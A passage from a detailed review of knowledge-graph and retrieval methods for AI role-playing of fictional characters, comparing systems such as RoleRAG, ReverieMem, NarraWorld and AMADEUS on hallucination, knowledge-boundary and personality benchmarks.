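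A second test did measure leakage, using 600 scenarios from 20 books. GPT-4o compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that leaked less. When GPT-4o also played the characters, DREAM won 82.2% of comparisons with the fixed profile and 95.4% of those with ordinary text retrieval. When Llama 3.1 8B played them, it won 61.6% and 78.5%. Five fans of the books checked 60 of the scenarios and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's choices (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79). But win rates only show which method leaked less, so DREAM could still leak often.

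On a third test, in which models predicted characters' decisions in 100 multiple-choice questions, DREAM scored within about one point of the best rival and slightly behind it with Llama, a difference too small to show which method is better.

DREAM's way of finding the time point could also cause leaks. It finds the events most similar to the current scene and uses their latest timestamp as the limit. If a user asks first-year Harry about the Yule Ball, the most similar event may be the ball itself, which would move the limit to his fourth year. Letting the user set the moment, as *Living the Novel* does, avoids this.

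Evidence from outside role-play suggests that a graph should cover both characters and events. *PonsRAG* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one layer of facts about characters and another of plot events in order, then links related entries across the two. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions about long novels, the character layer alone gave 52.4% accuracy and the plot layer alone 55.0%. Using both layers gave 61.1%, and adding the links raised this to 77.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from connecting facts about characters to plot events.

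### How accurate the finished graph is

The graph's accuracy depends on the model reading the book correctly, which few projects measure. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Multi-Dimensional Relationship Extraction from Novels*, note that novels often imply characters' relationships without stating them, and they had to create their own labelled dataset of Chinese novels to study the problem. Lin reviews an earlier graph of *Dream of the Red Chamber* by Yuan and Liu, who checked their extraction against three hand-labelled chapters.

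Lin's own check also covered three chapters. Of 98 extracted relations and events, 71 were fine, 17 needed changes in presentation and 10 were wrong. The error rate is 10.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 17.8%. Five of the ten errors were false relations, four had quotations that didn't match the text and one had the wrong type. One false relation swapped the sleeping quarters of two characters. The chapters were full of family and social scenes, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the book.

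Even if only 5% of the graph's relations were false, the errors would matter for role-play. If they were spread evenly and a program put ten relations into each prompt, about 40% of prompts would contain at least one false relation. The character would then state it as if it came from the source work.

Lin also wrote rules to catch impossible facts, such as a loop in the family tree or a servant who is a close blood relative of a rival household. The rules flagged 142 entries across the novel but missed all ten errors that the human check found. An error such as calling a grandparent a parent doesn't break any of the rules.

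The most common error came from the prompt. Lin's instructions included a sample record with the field "chapter: 1" and didn't tell the model which chapter it was reading. In 54 of the 120 chapters, the model copied the sample, which put 1,099 of 2,497 triples in chapter 1 by mistake. In a graph with a time filter, all those facts would have been available from the beginning of the story. Because each triple came with a quotation, a program could look up the quotations in the novel and correct all 1,099 labels without using a model. The same error occurred when Lin tried the prompt on *Camel Xiangzi*, a modern Chinese novel.

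A graph can also be accurate and still lack the answer. Lin first extracted about 20 triples per chapter, and the graph lacked the facts needed to answer two of three test questions about time. Extracting about 50 per chapter improved the quoted evidence but barely raised the share of correct answers, from 18.9% to 19.6%. The share rose to 54.5% when the program used the passages around the triples as well as the triples. The graph then served as a way to find relevant passages, which is a good reason to keep the full text alongside it, as *Beyond Linear Context* also does.

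After further changes, Lin tested the system once on 120 new questions. A model judge marked 86.6% of its answers correct, against 85.0% for a simpler program that searched the text directly and 27.4% for the same model with no text. On a stricter word-matching score, the graph got 73.3% and the text search 67.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The graph gained 8.9 points on questions about time and nothing on questions about place. Its gain on the two together was smaller than its gain on general questions, although Lin had expected it to help most with time and place.

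Automatic quality checks don't replace reading the entries. *Beyond Linear Context* accepts a finished graph if at most 60% of its nodes are isolated, it has at least one edge for every two nodes, and the program rejected no more than 55% of the proposed relations. A graph could meet all three conditions and still include the wrong Tom Riddle. For *Camel Xiangzi*, Lin had 26 relations from three chapters reviewed by hand, which led to six corrections and seven deletions. An expert estimated the work at 25 to 35 minutes, or about ten minutes a chapter.

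## Retrieving from the graph and deciding what the character may know

A graph of a whole series holds far more than a prompt should contain, including much that the character never learned. A program has to choose which entries are relevant to the user's question and which of those the character may use. RoleRAG makes both choices together, just before the role-playing model answers.

### Three ways to handle a question

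Wang and colleagues divide retrieval into four steps:

1. A language model imagines the context that a good answer would draw on. If a user asks Harry about his flying lessons, the imagined context might mention Madam Hooch, whose name isn't in the question.
2. The model reads a summary of the character, which comes from the graph, and lists the entities in the question and in the imagined context.
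3. It labels each entity as inside or outside the character's knowledge, with a reason, and as specific (a person, say) or general (hobbies, interests).
4. The program fetches different material for each label and adds it to the prompt beside the character summary.

In one of their examples, a user asks Beethoven about his relationship with Haydn and Mozart. The model lists all three composers and labels them specific and familiar to Beethoven, noting that Haydn taught him and that he had no direct relationship with Mozart. The program finds the three in the graph by comparing embeddings and looking up their names in the table of aliases. It then copies their descriptions and their relations to Beethoven into the prompt. The relation with Haydn covers lessons in counterpoint and introductions to musicians in Vienna, while the relation with Mozart mentions only an influence on Beethoven's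 style. The model can answer from these facts instead of inventing a friendship with Mozart.

A question such as "What do you do for fun, Harry?" doesn't mention anything specific to look up, so the program starts at Harry's node, takes every node one edge away and drops those whose type doesn't fit the question. It might keep Quidditch and discard Privet Drive, the street where his aunt and uncle live.

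Some questions concern things the character can't know. One test question asks a figure from ancient China about Apollo 11. The model labels the mission as outside his knowledge and gives a reason, for example that it took place long after his death. The program passes that reason to the role-playing model to make it less likely to answer.

A language model assigns these labels by its own judgment, because the graph doesn't record who knows what. That is probably good enough for topics outside the character's world, such as Apollo 11, or *Star Wars* for Harry. Gaps in what a character knows about their own world are harder to catch. Hermione knows about the Invisibility Cloak, so a question about the morning Harry unwrapped it could easily pass the check even though she wasn't there. A question about the Yule Ball could also pass for a first-year Harry, since the summary of him isn't tied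 to a time point.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested RoleRAG on three sets of questions. The first has 140 questions that they wrote for seven Harry Potter characters, and none of the questions are out of scope. The second, RoleBench-zh, has 357 questions for five historical and fictional Chinese characters, including 117 that are out of scope. The third has 859 questions from Character-LLM, including 45 that are out of scope.

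The RoleRAG paper compares the method with a plain role-playing prompt, ordinary text retrieval, a one-paragraph character profile and GraphRAG, a general-purpose graph retrieval system from 2024. GPT-4o rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 10 and gave each answer a 1 if it respected the limits of the character's knowledge and a 0 if it did not. People checked and corrected the scores on the first two sets. The third set was too long to check by hand, so its scores are averages of two GPT-4o runs.

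The table shows the results when GPT-4o-mini played the characters. Lower is better for hallucination and higher is better for the boundary score.

| Method | Hallucination, Harry Potter | Hallucination, RoleBench-zh | Hallucination, Character-LLM | Boundary score, RoleBench-zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.12 | 4.20 | 1.49 | 0.714 |
| Text retrieval | 1.75 | 3.93 | 1.31 | 0.709 |
| Character profile | 2.02 | 3.75 | 1.32 | 0.733 |
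| GraphRAG | 1.78 | 3.43 | 1.31 | 0.717 |
| RoleRAG | 1.57 | 2.70 | 1.21 | 0.857 |

RoleRAG lowered the Harry Potter score from 2.12 to 1.57, about half of the possible reduction, since a perfect answer scores 1. Ordinary text retrieval achieved two-thirds of that improvement, so most of the benefit on these questions came simply from having access to the books.

On RoleBench-zh, text retrieval achieved less than a fifth of RoleRAG's improvement. One likely reason is that a third of those questions are out of scope. Text retrieval always returns the closest passages it can find, which doesn't help when the question is about something the character can't know, such as Apollo 11. GraphRAG has the same weakness, and its boundary score was almost identical to the plain prompt's. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* also judges ordinary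 graph retrieval unsuitable for questions outside a character's persona.

The boundary score covers more than refusals, because an ordinary question also earns a 1 if the answer fits the character's story. The published values of 0.714, 0.717 and 0.857 correspond to 255, 256 and 306 of all 357 answers, and no whole number of answers to the 117 out-of-scope questions would give them. RoleRAG therefore got 51 more answers right than the plain prompt did, but some of those may be better answers to ordinary questions rather than better refusals. Wang and colleagues also plotted the out-of-scope questions separately and report that RoleRAG helped there regardless of model size.

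The human checkers corrected GPT-4o's scores only lightly. They spent about three hours on 357 answers, or 30 seconds each, and could read GPT-4o's reasoning while checking. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4o tends to give flattering scores, that these can mislead the checkers, and that the checkers mostly changed scores only for serious faults. They expect this to hide some of the differences between methods. It could also hide errors that GPT-4o missed in every method's answers.

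### Merging names and checking the boundary

Unlike GraphRAG, RoleRAG merges aliases when it builds the graph and uses the labelled retrieval described above. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wang and colleagues tested RoleBench-zh with each one switched on and off. When they switched off RoleRAG's retrieval, they used GraphRAG's "local search", which starts at the nodes most similar to the question and spreads out to their neighbours.

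| Alias merging | Retrieval | Hallucination | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Local search | 4.13 | 0.745 |
| Yes | Local search | 3.41 | 0.770 |
| No | RoleRAG's | 3.45 | 0.762 |
| Yes | RoleRAG's | 2.70 | 0.857 |

Merging alone lowered the hallucination score by 0.72, and the new retrieval alone lowered it by a similar amount, 0.67. Together they lowered it by 1.43, close to the sum of the separate reductions.

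On the boundary score, by contrast, merging alone gained about nine answers out of 357 and the new retrieval alone about six, but the two together gained 40. So the check did very little on a graph with unmerged names. This may be because the model decides what is familiar from a summary of the character, and the summary is incomplete when half of the character's life is recorded under another name. The paper doesn't test that explanation.

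The ablation also has two weaknesses. It turns the whole retrieval step on or off, including the lookup of details, so it can't isolate the effect of the boundary labels. And the version with neither part should behave much like GraphRAG, but it scored 4.13 for hallucination, compared with GraphRAG's 3.43, an unexplained gap as large as the effect of either part.

### Who gains and who doesn't

Minor characters gained most. Hallucination fell from 2.21 to 1.34 for Padma Patil and from 2.46 to 1.68 for Ludo Bagman, a Ministry official who appears mainly in the fourth book. For Harry himself it rose from 1.69 to 1.97, and for Voldemort from 1.85 to 1.98. (The paper doesn't name the model behind these figures, but they are close to the average of the six it tested.)

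This fits the idea that a graph mainly supplies missing detail, which a model playing Harry hardly needs. Retrieval did bring more of his story into the answers, and the score for showing knowledge of the character rose from 7.77 to 8.11. But an answer that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong, and an entry that condenses seven books into a paragraph may not help with the details.

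The results also depend on the model. On Harry Potter, RoleRAG slightly increased hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.20 to 2.35. Every other kind of added material increased it more, to 2.83 with GraphRAG, 3.21 with text retrieval and 3.66 with the character profile. On RoleBench-zh, RoleRAG greatly reduced the same model's hallucination, from 6.23 to 4.13.

Wang and colleagues observed that smaller models made less use of the facts in the prompt. On questions about specific events in the Harry Potter books, hallucination barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but fell by 0.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and by almost 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini and for Doubao Pro, a commercial model made for role-play. The check still helped Doubao Pro despite its training for role-play, raising its boundary score on RoleBench-zh from 0.860 to 0.952, the highest of any model tested.

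RoleRAG wasn't always the best method either. With Mistral Small, a 22B model, the one-paragraph profile had a better boundary score on RoleBench-zh (0.711 against 0.678). None of the six models is current, and the stronger ones available now may need RoleRAG less or use it better.

All the tests used single questions and answers. In a long conversation, an invented detail from the third reply is still in the prompt for the tenth, and the character may build on it. Wang and colleagues left this problem for later work.

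They also report "numerous instances" in which a model contradicted the facts it had just received. Better retrieval can't fix this. Training a model to rely on the facts in its prompt might, but one attraction of retrieval is that it works with any model without further training.

### Recording who knows each fact

RoleRAG uses a model to decide, at the last step, what the character would know. ReverieMem, which Tang and colleagues built, records this while building the graph. Each fact is a triple with two additions: its cause, if the book gives one, and a list of the characters who could know it. Characters are listed if they took part in the event, witnessed it, or belong to an organisation where the information is public, or if everyone in that world knows it. For example, Inspector Lestrade might be listed for the details of a case because he belongs to Scotland Yard, but not for a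 deduction made at Baker Street when he wasn't there.

When someone questions Lestrade, the program searches only the facts whose lists include him. It also searches summaries of the scenes he was in, written in his voice. A language model drafted the lists for 12,468 facts from eight novels, and the researchers checked them against the text and removed doubtful cases.

Their test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and an option to decline. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer, and in the other 1,944 it could not. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean, so a method can't do well by always answering or always declining:

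combined score = (2,442 + 1,944) ÷ (2,442 ÷ share of knowable questions answered correctly + 1,944 ÷ share of unknowable questions declined)

GPT-5 mini played the characters throughout.

| Method | Knowable: correct | Unknowable: declined | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Text retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| HippoRAG, a general graph-based method | 65.4% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
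| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem, ignoring the lists | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem, with shuffled lists | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

The last two rows show the effect of the lists more clearly than RoleRAG's ablation shows the effect of its labels, because the facts stay the same and only the lists change. Ignoring the lists lowered the score by 31 points on questions the character should decline. Shuffling them left refusals almost as high but more than halved the correct answers, because the program was now hiding facts at random, so the lists are useful only if they are accurate.

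The size of ReverieMem's advantage over other methods is less certain. The lists that control what it retrieves use the same kind of labels as the answer key, and the same people checked both. Other methods had to infer those people's judgments. Even with the lists, the model answered almost one in five questions it should have declined. Tang and colleagues note that nobody outside the team has yet checked the labels.

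Zhang's experiments with overheard secrets independently support removing facts instead of warning the model about them. A sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language reduced leaks by 33 percentage points across 11 models with downloadable weights, but six models still leaked at rates of 39 to 69 points. Zhang then replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The average leak fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still used the information they were allowed to have.

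Deleting the event altogether also stopped the leaks, but in a test with four of the models, only 32% of replies then mentioned the part the character could have noticed, compared with 100% when the prompt described that part. A graph for Hermione should therefore leave out the unwrapping of the Cloak but keep whatever Harry told her about it afterwards.

Zhang also tried leaving the decision to the model, as RoleRAG does, by asking it to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This reduced leakage by about 65% on average, but the result depended on what the models put in the list. When the character couldn't understand what was said, GLM-4.7-Flash still included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists.

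These results suggest that giving reasons, as RoleRAG does, carries a risk. "Apollo 11 took place long after your death" is harmless, but "Ron doesn't know that Scabbers is Peter Pettigrew" puts the secret in the prompt, even though it correctly describes the limit of Ron's knowledge. Writing that Ron believes Scabbers is an ordinary rat would be safer, but a graph that stores only true facts has no entry for that belief.

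### When the character is wrong

A graph of a novel normally records what is true in the story, and characters act on what they believe. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Friar Laurence gives Juliet a drug that makes her seem dead. His letter explaining the plan never reaches Romeo, whose servant tells him that she has died. Suppose a user meets Romeo in the tomb and asks why Juliet's lips are still red. An accurate graph contains these facts:

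| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Friar Laurence | gives a sleeping potion to | Juliet |
| Juliet | takes | sleeping potion |
| Juliet | is | alive |

If the program retrieves all three rows, Romeo explains that Juliet is only drugged, and he has no reason to drink his poison. A filter based on story time doesn't help, because Juliet takes the potion before Romeo reaches the tomb. A list of who knows each fact works better, because it would hide all three rows from him. But the prompt then contains nothing about whether Juliet is alive, so Romeo may say he isn't sure, which is also wrong because he is certain that she is dead.

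The right answer is a confident statement that is false in the story, so a check of factual precision against the play's events would mark it as an error. With a play this famous, a model may well supply Romeo's belief correctly even if the graph lacks it. It can't do that for a character in an obscure novel, where a graph is most useful.

The remedy is to store the belief as a fact about Romeo: he believes that Juliet is dead, he has believed it since his servant's news, and the belief is false. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for labelling the beliefs of characters in stories, could supply the fields. It records whether a belief is true, false or unknown, who could know it, and whether it came from perception, memory, inference or someone else's testimony. Romeo's belief would be labelled false and based on testimony.

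Some existing systems store each character's beliefs separately. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a program that reads a short story and builds one graph of the true state of the world and another of each character's beliefs. To answer where Bob thinks the celery is, the program uses Bob's graph as if it described the real world. *EnigmaToM* (2025) starts with a graph of where every event happens, then derives one for each character from what that character could perceive. Both systems were built to answer questions about stories, not to role-play their characters.

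The closest thing to a belief graph for role-play is NarraWorld, which *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) presents as a memory for programs that write long fiction. It keeps facts about the world apart from each character's beliefs, and the beliefs may be false. In the paper's example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. NarraWorld handles this in three steps:

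1. It records the move and the key's new location, and keeps the old location with the period during which it was true.
2. It works out who saw the move, heard about it or could infer it, and links those characters to the new location. Mara gets a link because she moved the key.
3. Leo gets no link, so his earlier belief stands. When the story returns to him, he looks in the drawer.

Romeo's case needs one more kind of link, because his servant tells him something untrue. NarraWorld allows for this too, since a character can acquire a belief through communication and that belief may contradict the facts. ReverieMem might partly handle it, because its scene summaries record what a character inferred at the time, and the model writes them without seeing later scenes. Romeo's summary of his servant's visit could therefore record Juliet as dead.

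Removing the beliefs from NarraWorld lowered its average score for long stories from 90.2 to 86.0 out of 100, while removing the links between events lowered it to 81.1. The beliefs seem to matter, but less than the links. GPT-5 wrote the stories from five openings, with three attempts at each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them. The judge agreed only moderately with human readers (a rank correlation of 0.55).

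NarraWorld also did well in a role-playing test with 2,880 conversations. It scored 4.57 out of 5 for understanding the character, compared with 4.41 for the next best system. It stayed in character 87.2% of the time, slightly less often than a model given the whole conversation history (87.9%). None of the test's six measures is specific to false beliefs, so the results don't show whether NarraWorld, playing Romeo, would go on believing that Juliet was dead.

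Beliefs about other people's beliefs add a further difficulty. Friar Laurence at first assumes that Romeo has read his letter, and he hurries to the tomb once he learns that it was never delivered. To play him properly, a model needs a record of what he thinks Romeo believes. With ten characters there are 10 sets of beliefs about the world, 90 sets about what somebody else believes, and 810 at the next level, so a builder would have to limit storage to the few that the plot depends on. The builder would also have to extract each one from text that often leaves it implicit, and a mistake would give the character a false belief that isn't in the book.

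Tang and colleagues say they have yet to test cases such as unreliable narrators, witnesses who contradict each other, and detective plots built on hidden information. A developer could start smaller by adding questions where the correct answer is what the character believes, even though it is false in the story. Romeo passes if he says that Juliet is dead, and fails if he mentions the potion or says he doesn't know.

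## When a graph does better or worse than plain text

Building a graph of a novel takes far more work than cutting the text into chunks, so a graph is worth building only if it gives clearly better answers. Two studies from August 2025 had conflicting results. In one, GPT-4o made fewer unsupported statements with a graph than with text retrieval or a prose summary. In the other, GPT-4.1 answered slightly fewer questions correctly with a graph than with no outside material.

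### Three museum characters

In *Beyond Simple Personas*, Pal and Traum (2025) worked with three virtual characters that once answered visitors' questions in American museums. Sergeant Blackwell is a sarcastic soldier, and Ada and Grace are twins who explain computer exhibits in Boston. Writers had scripted all of the characters' replies, 96 for Blackwell and 136 for the twins. A language model turned these replies into triples, so that "I am a police officer" would become (character, occupation, police officer).

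Pal and Traum then compared four ways of answering 397 questions to Blackwell and 192 to the twins:

- **Graph:** GPT-4o gets every triple in its prompt each time, with no search.
- **Summary:** GPT-4o gets a prose summary of the scripted replies.
- **Text retrieval:** A program finds the three most similar questions in the script and gives GPT-4o those questions and their answers.
- **Selector:** NPCEditor, the program the museums used, picks a scripted reply and writes nothing new.

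Lynx, a model trained to detect hallucination, checked each answer against the whole script. Gemini rated voice and relevance. Each cell gives Blackwell's result first and the twins' second.

| Method | Factual support (0 to 1) | Voice (1 to 5) | Relevance (up to 5) | Seconds until reply begins | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.73 / 0.87 | 3.65 / 3.85 | 4.53 / 4.67 | 3.75 / 7.85 | 204 / 220 |
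| Summary | 0.54 / 0.81 | 3.85 / 3.98 | 4.46 / 4.53 | 3.45 / 7.34 | 252 / 430 |
| Text retrieval | 0.36 / 0.77 | 3.94 / 4.00 | 4.35 / 4.41 | 0.38 / 0.50 | 342 / 489 |
| Selector | not scored | 4.18 / 4.04 | 3.46 / 3.29 | 0.01 / 0.01 | not given |

The graph's lead over text retrieval is hard to interpret, because the two prompts held very different amounts of material. Blackwell's prompt averaged 110 tokens with text retrieval and 2,182 with the graph. If the three retrieved answers didn't cover a question, GPT-4o had to make up an answer, and Lynx marked it against a script that was mostly missing from the prompt.

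The summary is a fairer comparison, since its prompts were almost as long as the graph's. The graph still did better, partly because a summary drops details. When a visitor asked who Norman Cahners was, the summary version replied that it had no information, while the graph version correctly called him a publisher and supporter of the museum. The summary also made it easier for GPT-4o to invent details. When asked whether he liked Thanksgiving, the summary version of Blackwell talked about "the people I've lost", which isn't in the script, whereas the graph version deflected the question.

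Part of the gain may come from brevity, since replies were shortest with the graph. The experiment also omits an obvious comparison, putting the script itself in the prompt. With only 96 replies for Blackwell, it would have fitted easily. Without that test, it is unclear whether the triples helped or GPT-4o benefited from having nearly all the script's information in its prompt.

The graph scored lowest for voice, though for the twins its difference from the summary was not statistically significant. Triples record the content of a character's lines but not the style. In the script, the twins answer "who is older?" with a joke about Grace's program finishing twenty minutes before Ada's. The text retrieval version found and used the joke, while the graph version replied, "I am sorry, I do not have that information." The extraction prompt also excluded stock deflections such as "Why don't you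 just Google it", although they are part of how Blackwell talks.

The delay came from the prompt's length rather than the graph, since the summary was nearly as slow. With text retrieval, replies began about ten times sooner for Blackwell and fifteen times sooner for the twins, which matters for a character that speaks aloud.

### Fifteen anime characters

The opposing result comes from *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*, by researchers at the streaming company SOOP and Korea University. They built a test set called CharacterRAG from Namuwiki, a Korean wiki. Annotators rewrote the material on 15 anime characters from each character's point of view and removed things the character wouldn't know, such as popularity polls and editors' speculation. The pages average about 65,000 characters of text and keep their sections and subsections.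 Each page comes with 30 questions, for a total of 450.

The researchers tested LightRAG, a general-purpose graph retrieval system from 2024, against ordinary text retrieval and against CRAG, which adds web search. AMADEUS is their own method. The table shows how many answers contained the right fact.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 49.6% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
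| Text retrieval | 91.3% | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| LightRAG | 48.0% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| CRAG | 70.0% | 57.8% | 28.7% |
| AMADEUS | 92.7% | 88.0% | 78.9% |

LightRAG scored 10 to 43 points lower than text retrieval with every model. It still helped the two smaller models a great deal, so the graph must have contained plenty of useful facts. GPT-4.1 answered about half the questions correctly unaided but, oddly, got seven fewer right with LightRAG.

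Declining to answer could explain this. According to the paper, existing retrieval methods, including LightRAG, tend to produce replies such as "I'm sorry, but I don't have specific information", which count as wrong. If GPT-4.1 used only the retrieved material, it would have left out other information it could have provided. LightRAG's hallucination score would help test this explanation, but the paper leaves it blank. The figures therefore show that LightRAG gave fewer correct answers, but they don't show that it invented more.

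The researchers also tested personality by asking each character 60 questions from the MBTI questionnaire and 120 about the Big Five traits. They compared the results with the types fans had voted for online. LightRAG and text retrieval both matched 65% of the reference traits on the MBTI. Text retrieval matched 72.0% on the Big Five, while LightRAG matched only 34.7%.

That last figure looks like a scoring error. Each trait has two possible values, so random guessing would match about half. LightRAG's published types are wrong on curiosity for all 15 characters, labelling the 12 whom fans consider inquisitive as incurious and the other three as inquisitive. That pattern is very unlikely unless the system detected the trait and something then reversed the scale. Reversing all five traits would raise LightRAG's score to 65.3%, almost the same as its MBTI result.

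### Whether graphs are "unsuitable"

The paper concludes that graph-based retrieval is unsuitable for role-playing because graphs take a lot of resources to build, make it difficult to add or remove facts, and don't keep a persona consistent. The first two reasons matter much more for the streamers SOOP has in mind, whose details change from day to day, than for a finished novel.

The evidence for the third reason comes from one system, LightRAG, which wasn't designed for characters. The paper attributes its poor answers partly to "entity ambiguity", which alias merging addresses. LightRAG has no alias merging made for characters and no check on what they know. RoleRAG has both, and it beat a general-purpose graph system in its developers' own tests. The SOOP researchers cite RoleRAG but didn't test it. They were also promoting a competing method, and researchers often tune competing systems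 less than their own.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), who had no role-playing system to promote, tested LightRAG and other graph systems in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*. They used novels from before the 20th century, partly because models were less likely to have absorbed them in training. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, LightRAG scored 58.6% on questions about a single fact, and text retrieval scored 60.9%. This gap of about two points suggests that the 43-point gap with GPT-4.1 came more from that particular set-up than from graphs in general.

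LightRAG did worse than text retrieval on creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article (23.8% to 38.3%). These tasks are closer to role-play than factual questions are, since the model has to do more than repeat what it finds. On medical guidelines, though, LightRAG beat text retrieval at the same kind of task (67.9% to 60.6%).

Some graph systems may do worse partly because they add too much irrelevant text to the prompt. For questions that join several facts from the novels, LightRAG retrieved 85.5% of the evidence needed, compared with 64.5% for text retrieval, but its material scored 37.5 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 82.1 for text retrieval. The paper gives the average length of LightRAG's prompts for the novels as 100,832 tokens in one place and about 10,000 in another, while text retrieval without reranking used 879. HippoRAG 2, a newer graph system, used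 about 1,000 tokens and scored higher than LightRAG on all four kinds of question about the novels.

### Inferring an answer from past behaviour

AMADEUS addresses a gap that affects graphs and text alike. A user may ask something that no stored fact answers, such as whether the character keeps a tidy room. Instead of settling for the nearest passages, AMADEUS looks for behaviour that suggests an answer:

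1. It cuts the character's page into chunks as long as the longest paragraph, with each overlapping the next by half, and adds the section headings to each chunk.
2. It goes through the chunks in order of similarity to the question. For each, GPT-4.1 decides whether the passage reveals a belief or trait that would help to answer. The search stops after two such passages or 30 attempts.
3. If it finds none, it uses the most similar chunks instead.
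4. GPT-4.1 summarises the character's beliefs and traits from those passages. The role-playing model receives the summary along with the ordinary search results.

In the paper's example, someone asks Yui Hirasawa, a schoolgirl guitarist, whether she is confident that everything will work out. Her page doesn't contain the answer. AMADEUS finds a scene in which she assures a bandmate that the entrance exams will go fine, and another in which she calls her band amazing "because we're together". It infers that she is optimistic and trusts her friends, and Yui replies cheerfully, in keeping with those traits.

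AMADEUS barely improves on text retrieval for factual questions. Out of 450, it answered six more correctly with GPT-4.1, seven more with Gemma and two more with Qwen. The benefit is in personality, where it matched 85.0% of MBTI traits and 81.3% of Big Five traits. Eleven people rated the inferred traits about 3.9 out of 5 for reasonableness. The search for revealing passages found nothing for 15% of the MBTI questions and 25% of the factual ones.

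The method suits questions about attitudes, but it can't establish what Yui ate on her tenth birthday. A model that has just read about her love of snacks might invent an answer. The method doesn't require plain text. DREAM's graphs record what a character felt and believed in each event, so they could supply the same kind of evidence.

### When the graph contains errors

All these comparisons use the graph as its builders left it, including any errors. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged a graph. Their 850 questions are about the real world, such as how Steve Jobs and Bill Gates differed as leaders. The facts came from DBpedia, a public graph extracted from Wikipedia, which they trimmed to about 152 edges per question.

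With the graph intact, separate triples raised GPT-4o's factual precision to 72.5%, from 55.3% when it was asked directly without outside knowledge. Paths, which are chains of linked facts, raised it to 75.6%, and a connected piece of the graph raised it to 75.3%. Passages from Wikipedia itself raised it to 69.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step without outside material lowered it slightly, to 54.3%.

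Sui and colleagues then corrupted a growing share of the edges by deleting them, attaching them to the wrong node, swapping the relations of two edges, or replacing a relation with a similar but false one. Precision fell as more edges were corrupted. With triples or paths, it dropped below the step-by-step baseline once about half the edges were bad. Similar but false relations did more harm, and with them the graph helped only while fewer than 40% were wrong. Precision held up best with connected pieces of the graph, perhaps because the surrounding facts help a model detect one that doesn't fit.

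At the 40% threshold, about 61 of the graph's 152 edges are false, a far higher error rate than the 10% that Lin found in a graph of *Dream of the Red Chamber*. But this threshold is where a graph becomes worse than having none, and answers deteriorate well before it. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about Bill Gates, which may help them detect false claims about him. They don't have that help with a minor character in an obscure novel. Random errors are also easier to spot than systematic ones, such as merging the two Tom Riddles, which can produce a coherent but false biography.

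Missing facts may be the more common problem. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to build graphs from the documents behind two standard question sets. Only about 65% of the answers' entities appeared in the graphs. On one of the sets, HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.0 with triples alone, 42.6 with triples and the passages they came from, and 60.0 with ordinary text retrieval.

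### What decides the outcome

The most directly tested condition is the number of facts a question combines. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on novels, HippoRAG 2 scored about the same as text retrieval on questions that needed a single fact (60.1% against 60.9%) but much higher on questions that needed several (53.4% against 42.9%). These questions may favour graphs because the researchers generated them from a graph of the novels.

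Han and colleagues used NovelQA, a separate set of questions about novels, and found a smaller advantage. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about characters.

| Method | One fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 65.8% | 58.3% |
| Triples with their source passages | 36.8% | 52.1% |

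GraphRAG caught up with text retrieval on questions that joined several facts, but no graph did better than text retrieval on them. When those questions were about relationships between characters, text retrieval scored 75.3% and GraphRAG 67.4%, which is surprising because graphs record relationships. A graph probably isn't needed to answer "Which house is Padma Patil in?" It might help with "Which of your classmates has a twin in another house?", but not reliably.

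A graph also seems to help more when the source is poorly organised, though the evidence is indirect. CharacterRAG's pages already gather the facts about one character under headings, so a text search can often find a whole answer in one paragraph. A novel scatters those facts across chapters and under different names, so there is more for a graph to connect. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that on questions that join several facts, HippoRAG 2 beat text retrieval by 10.5 points on the novels but only 3.3 on the tidier medical guidelines. However, the questions differed too, and none of these studies tested the same questions on both a wiki page and the novel behind it.

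A graph can easily seem to improve results when the gain comes from having more material in the prompt. Han and colleagues tested this on news articles with Llama 3.1 70B. GraphRAG scored 71.2% and text retrieval 65.8%, but GraphRAG put 9,770 tokens in the prompt and text retrieval put in 3,631. When they let text retrieval use about as many tokens as GraphRAG, it scored 71.0%. GraphRAG kept a clear lead only on questions about the order of events (49.1% to 43.7%).

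The same reasoning probably applies to Pal and Traum's museum characters, whose whole graph fitted in the prompt, so the program couldn't fail to retrieve the right fact. DREAM's graphs of novels have about 4,000 nodes per character, so a program normally has to choose which nodes to put in the prompt, and a success with Blackwell doesn't show that it will choose well. No study here compared a whole graph with part of the same graph.

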